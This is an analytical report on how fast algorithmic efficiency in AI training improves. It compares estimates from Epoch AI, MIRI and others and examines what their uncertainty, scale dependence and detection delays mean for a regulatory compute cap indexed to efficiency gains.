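Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models tested on both models' benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

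The next step relates capability to compute:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If developers improve their methods, b rises, and the same F gives a higher C.

To estimate k, the authors looked at models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that doubling compute adds about 0.12 to the capability score. With k known, they calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor is therefore

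e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Across the three families, including their statistical error, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. The authors distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate therefore depends on how twelve models from one company responded to extra compute, however many benchmark scores went into the scale.

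The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The 6× estimate comes from tracking the most capable models. Tracking those with the highest b, meaning those that did best for the compute they used, gives 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

MIRI uses a simpler procedure that doesn't need k. It takes capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several capability levels, it lists the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models on a plot of the logarithm of compute against time shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. This measures catch-up progress, or how much less compute a developer needs to match an earlier model's capability.

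MIRI applied this to models from 2023 to 2025 and got twelve slopes. The slowest corresponds to a fall of about 2× a year, the fastest to about 30,000×, and the median to 16×. A weighted average gives 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×. The author chose the weights by judgement and gave zero weight to levels with only one or two models on the line.

The 60× average depends heavily on the single fastest slope. Without that capability level, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops to about 25× a year. The line for that level starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with what Epoch AI estimates was far less compute. MIRI acknowledges that training methods had not improved tenfold in that week, so the order of the two releases makes the fall in compute look steeper than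 it was. Even without Grok 3, though, the slope for that level is still about 3,000× a year.

A commenter on the post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with unusually large amounts of compute, caused most of the high overall result. The author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average was 44×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. When asked for a forecast for one capability level, the commenter expected the compute needed to fall about 13-fold in the following year, but added that this figure would overstate real progress.

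Errors in the compute estimates are harder to fix. The procedure looks for the model that used the least compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave efficiency gains of around 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. The author corrected those entries, but many developers don't publish their training compute, so others can only estimate it.

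As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. This implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by 40× a year or more. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it needs more computation each time someone uses it. Part of the saving in training is therefore offset by extra computation in use, which a cap on training compute doesn't count.

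*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies nearly the same procedure to its own scale and gets a median of about 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. The paper reports this estimate in an appendix, as less reliable than its main method. MIRI replies that the appendix uses more models than the twelve used to estimate k. Both arguments have merit. The main method needs an accurate value of k but has little data for it, while the appendix's simpler method needs accurate compute figures for the very models where errors are most likely.

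### What the ranges do to a cap

In Epoch AI's 2026 review of these estimates, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The review also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. Ho's own guess is 10× a year, and he is 80% confident that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, though he says he might guess differently on another day.

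Ho still thinks "several times a year" is a fair description, because different approaches broadly agree and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates efficiency gains of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison by working out how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the higher score.

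*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, points to closer agreement among three estimates: the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues; a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 3× a year, which Gundlach and colleagues derived in 2025 from the falling price of using AI models. But they measure different things. The first concerns how well models predicted text up to 2023, and the last concerns the cost of running models that developers have already trained. Their agreement is weak evidence of how much training compute a given capability needs today.

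The following table converts the main results to yearly factors and applies them to a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ranges are in parentheses.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | Yearly factor | Cap after one year, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 16 | 1.7× | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-2 since 2019, FLOP only, as cited by METR | 16 to 18 | 1.6× to 1.7× | 5.9 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
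| Ho and colleagues, preferred formula | 8 (5 to 14) | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ (1.9 × 10²⁴ to 5.5 × 10²⁴) |
| Ho and colleagues, ten formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ (3.9 × 10²² to 6.2 × 10²⁴) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 4.6 (2.1 to no halving) | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ (2 × 10²³ to 10²⁵) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) | 9× (3× to 40×) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (2.5 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²⁴) |
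| MIRI, median and weighted average | 2 to 3 | 16× to 60× | 1.7 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 2.8 (1.6 to 12) | 20× (2× to 200×) | 5 × 10²³ (5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²⁴) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10²⁴ (2 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴) |

The ranges represent different things. Those from Ho and colleagues are 95% confidence intervals, and those from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cover the results from three families of models. The overall judgements by MIRI and Ho are ranges in which each author is 80% confident. MIRI's range of 16× to 60× only reflects two ways of averaging the same slopes, so its author's overall range of 2× to 200× is a better guide to the uncertainty.

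An indexed cap looks workable with the interval from Ho and colleagues' preferred formula. After a year, the highest and lowest caps implied by that interval differ by a factor of about three. If a regulator used the central estimate and the true rate was anywhere in the interval, the cap would be too loose by a factor of at most 1.9, which a modest safety margin would cover.

With the pooled interval, the highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 160. Sixteen H100s would take about twelve years to complete a run at the highest cap and about four weeks at the lowest. A regulator who used the central estimate of 2.9× would face slack of a factor of 88 if the true rate were 256×. Few people believe the rate is that high, but the published models that Ho and colleagues used do not rule it out.

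The choice between central estimates also matters. If a regulator assumes 2.8× and MIRI's figure of 20× is right, slack reaches 7 after one year. The two figures differ partly because one method holds a base model's loss fixed while the other holds a finished model's benchmark scores fixed, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily close the gap.

Of these methods, rerunning old and new techniques against a fixed target best suits regulators who measure efficiency afresh at each revision of the cap, because it gives a ratio of compute at a known date rather than an average over many years. But it also has the least evidence at the scale of a cap, because the speedrun's models are small and Hernandez and Brown studied image classifiers. The broader estimates cover larger models but need several years of releases to show a meaningful trend.

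## Why do the estimates depend on the benchmark and the scale?

The estimates disagree partly because researchers measure different things, so more data would narrow some of these ranges but not eliminate the disagreement. An innovation can cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small training run and by a factor of twenty in a large one. A new dataset can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Other changes make finished models stronger or cheaper to use without affecting the compute needed for pretraining, the main training run.

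### Looking for the missing gains

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations produced this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a modern model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, one-billionth of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

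Most components had little effect on efficiency. SwiGLU, a formula that newer models apply inside each layer, improved it by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Changing how the size of parameter updates varies during training changed efficiency by less than 5%. One of the largest gains, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the model before each layer instead of after it.

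The gains also overlapped. Reversing four of the changes separately suggested a combined factor of 3.4, but reversing them together gave only 1.3. An old component probably works worse among modern ones than it did in the model it was designed for. Papers that introduce an innovation also tend to report larger gains than later comparisons show. A regulator who multiplied all the gains developers announced would therefore greatly overestimate efficiency.

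All the tested changes together gave a gain of less than 10×, including the replacement of the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading language-model design before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better datasets (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (2×). This brought the total to about 76×, still a factor of 290 below 22,000×.

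### Gains that grow with scale

Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

loss = L₀ + a/C^p

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the floor on loss, and a and p are constants. The larger p is, the faster loss falls as compute grows. The estimated p is 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for 2017-style transformers and 0.093 for modern transformers.

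If the old design has power p and the new one has power q, setting their losses equal gives

efficiency factor = k × C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the compute the old design needs and k is a constant. If p and q are equal, the new design saves the same factor at every size. For the move from LSTMs to modern transformers, the exponent 1 − p/q is 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The two kinds of transformer have almost the same p, so the innovations that separate them are worth about as much in a large run as in a small one.

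The other gain that grew with scale was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The older rule put most of any extra compute into parameters, so the imbalance got worse as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the correction gives a gain of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. A laboratory that compared the two rules at 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen little reason to switch.

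Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of leading models in 2023, gives gains of 352× from the move to transformers, 3.7× from the rebalancing and 2.6× from everything else measured. Together they come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. (The paper's abstract gives 6,930×, but the calculations in its text lead to the lower figure.) The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress of those years might come to only 20×, less than hardware improved over a decade.

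The 3,360× estimate is a long extrapolation, since Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent gains still accounted for most of the progress in every variant, so that conclusion depends less on the exponents than the total does. Scale can't explain all progress, however. Capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

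### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept one mixture-of-experts design and only made it larger each year, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers would stay at 2×. The apparent progress against LSTMs would require no new invention, because the design's advantage over them grows as developers use more compute.

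*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues to this effect. The extrapolation is too uncertain to support that claim, but the effect is certainly large enough to distort an index.

An indexed cap should use the best methods of its base date as the reference. If the base date is 2026, transformers and the corrected balance are already in the baseline and add nothing to E(t). Yet they account for most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, so the average rate from 2012 to 2023 is a poor guide to how fast a cap set now should fall. The right rate could be much lower, or higher for a while if researchers found another innovation as important as the transformer.

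In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate how fast efficiency improves when compute stays the same. The halving time is about seven months with the actual growth in compute from 2017 to 2025, but about thirteen months, or 1.9× a year, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the improvement at fixed compute still comes from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, would weaken more slowly than the usual figure of 3× a year suggests.

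That is a reasonable correction to the average, but some newer innovations may also help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2× advantage. Forethought cites two studies with much higher figures, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the advantage grows with compute.

### Which factor should a regulator use?

Suppose a new method is worth 2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 20× at 10²⁵. A model that took 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method now takes 5 × 10¹⁹, and one that took 10²⁵ now takes 5 × 10²³. Regulators had set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method in mind. If the factor grows by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, then at 10²⁴ it is

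2 × 10^(0.2 × 4) ≈ 12.6

Regulators should therefore lower the cap to 7.9 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares this cap with those they might set using other factors, and shows how much compute the old method would need to match a run at each new cap.

| Factor used | New cap, in FLOP | Old-method run with the same result, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, from tests at 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| 12.6×, at the original cap | 7.9 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
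| 20×, from tests at 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| 24×, from a new-method run of 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10²³ |

Using the small-scale factor sets the cap 6.3 times too high (12.6 ÷ 2). Because the new method's advantage keeps growing above the intended level, a developer at the limit gets a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method, which is ten times what the cap was meant to allow, not just 6.3 times.

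Regulators could easily arrive at the 24× figure by mistake if they took a model trained with the new method at the old limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and found that the old method would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The comparison is accurate, but that model is stronger than the cap was meant to allow.

To get the right factor, regulators could train one reference model with base-date methods at the original cap and record its results. Later, they would look for the smallest run in which newer methods match those results. Only the reference run would use as much compute as the original cap allows, since each successful later run would use less. Regulators would still have to decide which results to match and which newer methods to count.

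### Catching up with an existing model

Catch-up progress need not be as fast as progress at the frontier, where leading developers reach capabilities that no model had before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency grows equally fast at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but says it lacks the data to test this assumption.

Estimates of catch-up progress also reflect differences between developers working at the same time, as with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved fivefold every month, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

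A follower can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute and not its teacher's, so this would appear as an efficiency gain of more than 30×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason. Epoch AI doubts that distillation explains all of the measured gains, since studies that try to exclude it still find very fast progress.

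Distillation produces the access effect without the performance effect. If the strongest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a follower may be able to copy it with far less, but a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP gets no new capability by copying it.

Whether E(t) should include distillation therefore depends on where the cap is set. MIRI's draft sets its limit below the compute used to train dozens of existing models, some of them public. Developers who stay within the limit can distill those models, so regulators who leave out distillation would underestimate what a permitted run can produce. If the cap is instead set at the level of the largest run so far, developers have no stronger model to distill, and including distillation would lower the cap to offset a gain that cannot push anyone past the frontier.

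The parties could instead count the teacher's compute as part of each run. But then nobody could legally train on the outputs of a model whose training compute exceeded the cap, and inspectors would have to find out where all the training text came from.

### Better data and the choice of test

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separated the effects of data from those of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset. They trained models with combinations of the two and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency by 12× and the newer recipes by 3.7×. Together, they improved it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, well below the 44× that comes from multiplying the two gains.

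These results depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer programs, did worse than the 2019 dataset, which was made up of web pages linked from Reddit. The OLMES questions are mostly multiple-choice and written in ordinary English, so knowing about patents or programming helps little. Patel and Han expect a coding benchmark to give very different numbers.

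In one case, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two recipes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the NeoX model's recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on the OLMES benchmark but had a better loss on held-out educational text. An index based on OLMES would have raised the cap, while one based on loss would have lowered it. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark, but a regulator with only one of the two measures would not have seen that they disagreed.

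Small experiments may overstate the value of better data, whereas they understate the value of a design like the transformer. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one has enough to learn from it and still benefit from the extra quantity. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter. Regulators therefore can't correct for scale by multiplying every small-scale result by the same number.

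Developers can also choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. If scores then rise faster than general ability, an estimate based on them will be too high. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho guesses that this justifies only slightly lower estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Specialisation has a similar effect even when nobody is gaming a test. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. If regulators added more coding tests to an index, Anthropic would look more efficient even if it hadn't changed how it trains its models.

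### Gains after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers that a computer can check. Models trained this way can reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute.

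An index based on capability would include gains from post-training, which an index based on pretraining loss misses, but it might get their size wrong. Developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining. If outsiders leave that compute out, they attribute gains to better methods that came partly from more compute. Epoch AI's review includes only one yearly rate for post-training, an informal figure of 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

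These gains probably also depend on scale. A small model rarely solves a hard problem, so there are few correct answers to reward. Forethought expects larger models to benefit more, but has found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute.

The same model can also score higher if it uses more computation to answer each question, so the parties would have to set a limit on that computation for every test. If the limit were low, regulators would underestimate what a developer with plenty of chips could get from the model. Without a limit, they would credit the training method with results that partly come from the extra computation.

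### Why a price index is not an efficiency index

Prices are public and up to date, so they are an attractive substitute for secret compute figures. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running AI models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at openly available models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year.

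*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, for a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions. It notes that the rate is close to estimates for pretraining and treats the two as agreeing. It also gives the price-based figure half the weight in its overall estimate, because the ideal measure for its purposes is the efficiency of running models, which is the wrong quantity for a cap on training.

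The cost of running a model depends heavily on its size, and developers can make up for a smaller size by using more training compute. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much data, which doubles training compute. If the smaller model is just as capable, each token it produces costs about half as much. A price index would show a twofold improvement, even though the model took twice as much compute to train. This is common. Patel and Han say developers train leading models on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of training compute, to reduce running costs.

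Distillation lowers prices too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason for the 3× a year figure, because small models improve when the large models they learn from improve, and customers can then switch to a cheaper model of the same quality. Training the large model may still have taken more compute than ever. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising by 3× to 18× a year while the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell.

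Training costs have a similar problem, because they also fall when hardware gets cheaper or is used better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down Karpathy's 600-fold saving in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess, but it agrees with the FLOP-only estimates that METR cites.

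Even the trend in prices is unclear once models reason at length, because a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's listed price by the number of tokens it produces on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts for quality. From April 2025, the index rose by 0.31 a year, with an interval of −0.61 to 1.45, so it is unclear whether a completed task became cheaper or more expensive. Most of the difficulty comes from the token counts, which were measured in July or August 2026. Two-thirds of the observations combine one of these counts with a price from an earlier month.

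## How long does it take an outside observer to see a gain?

Outside estimates of algorithmic efficiency are always somewhat out of date. Before outsiders can measure an improved method, a developer has to discover it, complete a training run with it and release the model. Someone then has to test the model and estimate how much compute its training used. The detection lag is the time from a developer's first use of a method to its appearance in an outside estimate. For a single new model, the lag is roughly five months to a year. To establish that overall progress has sped up, outsiders also have to wait for later models, and in the best-documented case the total lag was more than two years.

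### The stages of delay

Outsiders cannot tell when a laboratory discovered a method it keeps secret, but public methods give an idea of how long adoption takes. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, and Kimi K2, a large model that uses Muon, came out in July 2025. Muon took at most 14 months to get from invention to a released large model. Developers rarely switch methods halfway through a large run, so a method invented after a run starts usually has to wait for the next one.

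The training run itself takes months. Notes in Epoch AI's data list 55 days for DeepSeek-V3. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra, though the basis for that figure is unclear. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Developers then spend more time on post-training and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model on 8 August 2022. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites a post shared by OpenAI's president for the training date. Epoch AI assumes a delay of only one quarter when it compares the compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the models they produced. A developer can also keep a model for its own use, as Anthropic has done, and then the wait has no upper limit.

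Testing is the quickest stage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, included a capability score for GPT-6 Astra 13 days after its release began.

| Stage | Duration | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 2 to 4 months | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-6 Astra |
| End of training to release | 3 to 7 months | Epoch AI's assumption, GPT-4 |
| Release to capability score | 2 weeks | GPT-6 Astra |
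| Release to compute estimate | From no time at all to never | Open models, closed models |
| Telling a new trend from noise | 2 to 3 months in simulations, 20 months in practice | Acceleration of 2024 |

Together, the first three stages take between five months and a year, even when outsiders get a good compute estimate on the day of release. This range is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models.

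### What the delay costs

If efficiency grows by a factor g a year and the estimate is T years old, then

slack = g^T

| Age of the estimate | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 32 | 465 |

Time spent on legal procedure adds to T. If the estimate is nine months old when a three-month procedure begins, slack reaches the full yearly factor g just before the new cap takes effect.

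Regulators could try to get ahead of the delay by assuming that efficiency has kept growing at the old rate, g₀, since the last measurement. The remaining slack is then

slack = (g ÷ g₀)^T

If the rate hasn't changed, slack is 1 and the delay has no effect. But if growth speeds up from 3× to 9× a year and regulators take 18 months to notice, slack is 3^1.5, or 5.2. Regulators who didn't extrapolate at all would have the same slack with growth steady at 3×. If growth instead slows to 1.5× a year, slack falls to 0.35 over the same 18 months, and the cap is almost three times tighter than intended.

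Extrapolation therefore works only while the rate of efficiency growth stays the same, and outsiders take longer to detect a change in that rate than a change in the level of efficiency. They can tell from a single well-documented model that efficiency is higher than it was at the base date, but to tell that it is growing faster, they need several models from before the change and several from after it.

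### Dating the acceleration of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best example of the delay before an outside observer sees a gain. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before.

The analysis started with 149 models released over four years and kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the break. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024, and the index rises by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

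Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and two lines scored lower than one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is good evidence of a break, but its date and the size of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3× to 3.1×.

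Outsiders had to wait because few models set records. By Epoch AI's scores, no model beat GPT-4 for eleven months after its release in March 2023. In the five months after the break, only three models set new records: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their scores were also imprecise. The interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro is almost nine points wide, but the faster trend gains only seven points more per year than the slower one. An analyst in August 2024 could hardly have distinguished a faster trend from a few lucky scores.

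The method also can't detect an acceleration until it is several months old. It excludes possible breaks near the start and end of the data, because a line through the last one or two points could have almost any slope.

Someone could have looked sooner than December 2025, since a METR paper from March 2025 had already pointed to a possible acceleration in the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly its method could detect an acceleration by simulating ten years of model releases, about 60 a year, with a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

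But in simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A regulator who lowered the cap at every alarm would often do so for no reason. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95×, just short of the paper's 2× threshold, so it would not have raised an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught this acceleration but produced more false alarms.

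To get a rough upper estimate of what the wait could cost a cap, assume that training compute grew at the same pace before and after the break, so that better methods explain the whole speed-up. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. With the paper's k of 0.168, the yearly efficiency factor would have grown by

e^((0.689 − 0.352) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 7.4

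Regulators who kept extrapolating the old rate for 20 months would have had slack of 7.4^(20/12), or about 28. The k from the Llama 2 models gives 17, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 108. The true figure was probably lower, because the new reasoning models also used more compute after pretraining and for each answer.

More data has made the acceleration more certain, but not its size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. Three measures showed an acceleration. The best fit for those three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working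 code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

A later analysis by Epoch AI starts the faster trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and finds growth of 14 points a year since then. This is five months after the earlier break, a difference that would matter to a regulator who projects efficiency from the date of the break. Epoch AI has also said that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case no single date marks the change.

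Some researchers see a slowdown in similar data. The conference paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fits an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements of task length and concludes that the period of fastest growth has already passed. An S-curve and an exponential look almost the same until well past the midpoint, so a few early points can support either. Two governments with different interests could each justify the cap they prefer with a credible curve.

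### Have discoveries sped up in 2026?

An outside observer can also search public records for a faster rate of discovery instead of waiting for finished models. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects data on software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithmic efficiency. It treats January 2026 as the date from which the effects of AI might become visible.

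Discoveries of vulnerabilities have clearly accelerated. Developers of the data-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Mathematics has probably accelerated too, though it is harder to say by how much. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. Researchers using AI also solved three problems from well-known lists during the year.

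The efficiency data show no clear change. METR followed seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for training an image classifier, the speed of the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent acceleration. AI systems set a few of the records in the two training contests, but those gains were not unusually large.

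This is weak evidence that algorithmic efficiency in AI is still improving at its old pace. Only the two contests involve training neural networks, and both measure time instead of FLOP. Several series also produce too few results to show a recent change. Gurobi's makers publish one speed comparison a year, and the last four showed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. Nobody has improved the record in a text-compression contest since October 2023. A database of vulnerabilities may gain hundreds of entries in a month, so a change of pace shows up there much sooner.

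Even the NanoGPT record is hard to interpret. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025 and steady progress afterwards. METR counts only five contributions credited to AI, but thinks contestants may have used AI without saying so. AI agents did all the data collection and analysis for METR's note, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding efficiency gains at an increasing rate without disclosing them. If so, the public series could stay flat while the companies' own methods improved faster than before. A regulator could treat a sharp rise in the public series as a warning, but shouldn't take the lack of one as reassurance.

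### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate, or stop separating the best models, within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated.

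METR's time horizon measurements have reached a similar limit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By April 2026, the longest horizon was about 17 hours, but Globaia, a website that charts these trends, notes that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. METR would need longer tasks to measure stronger models accurately.

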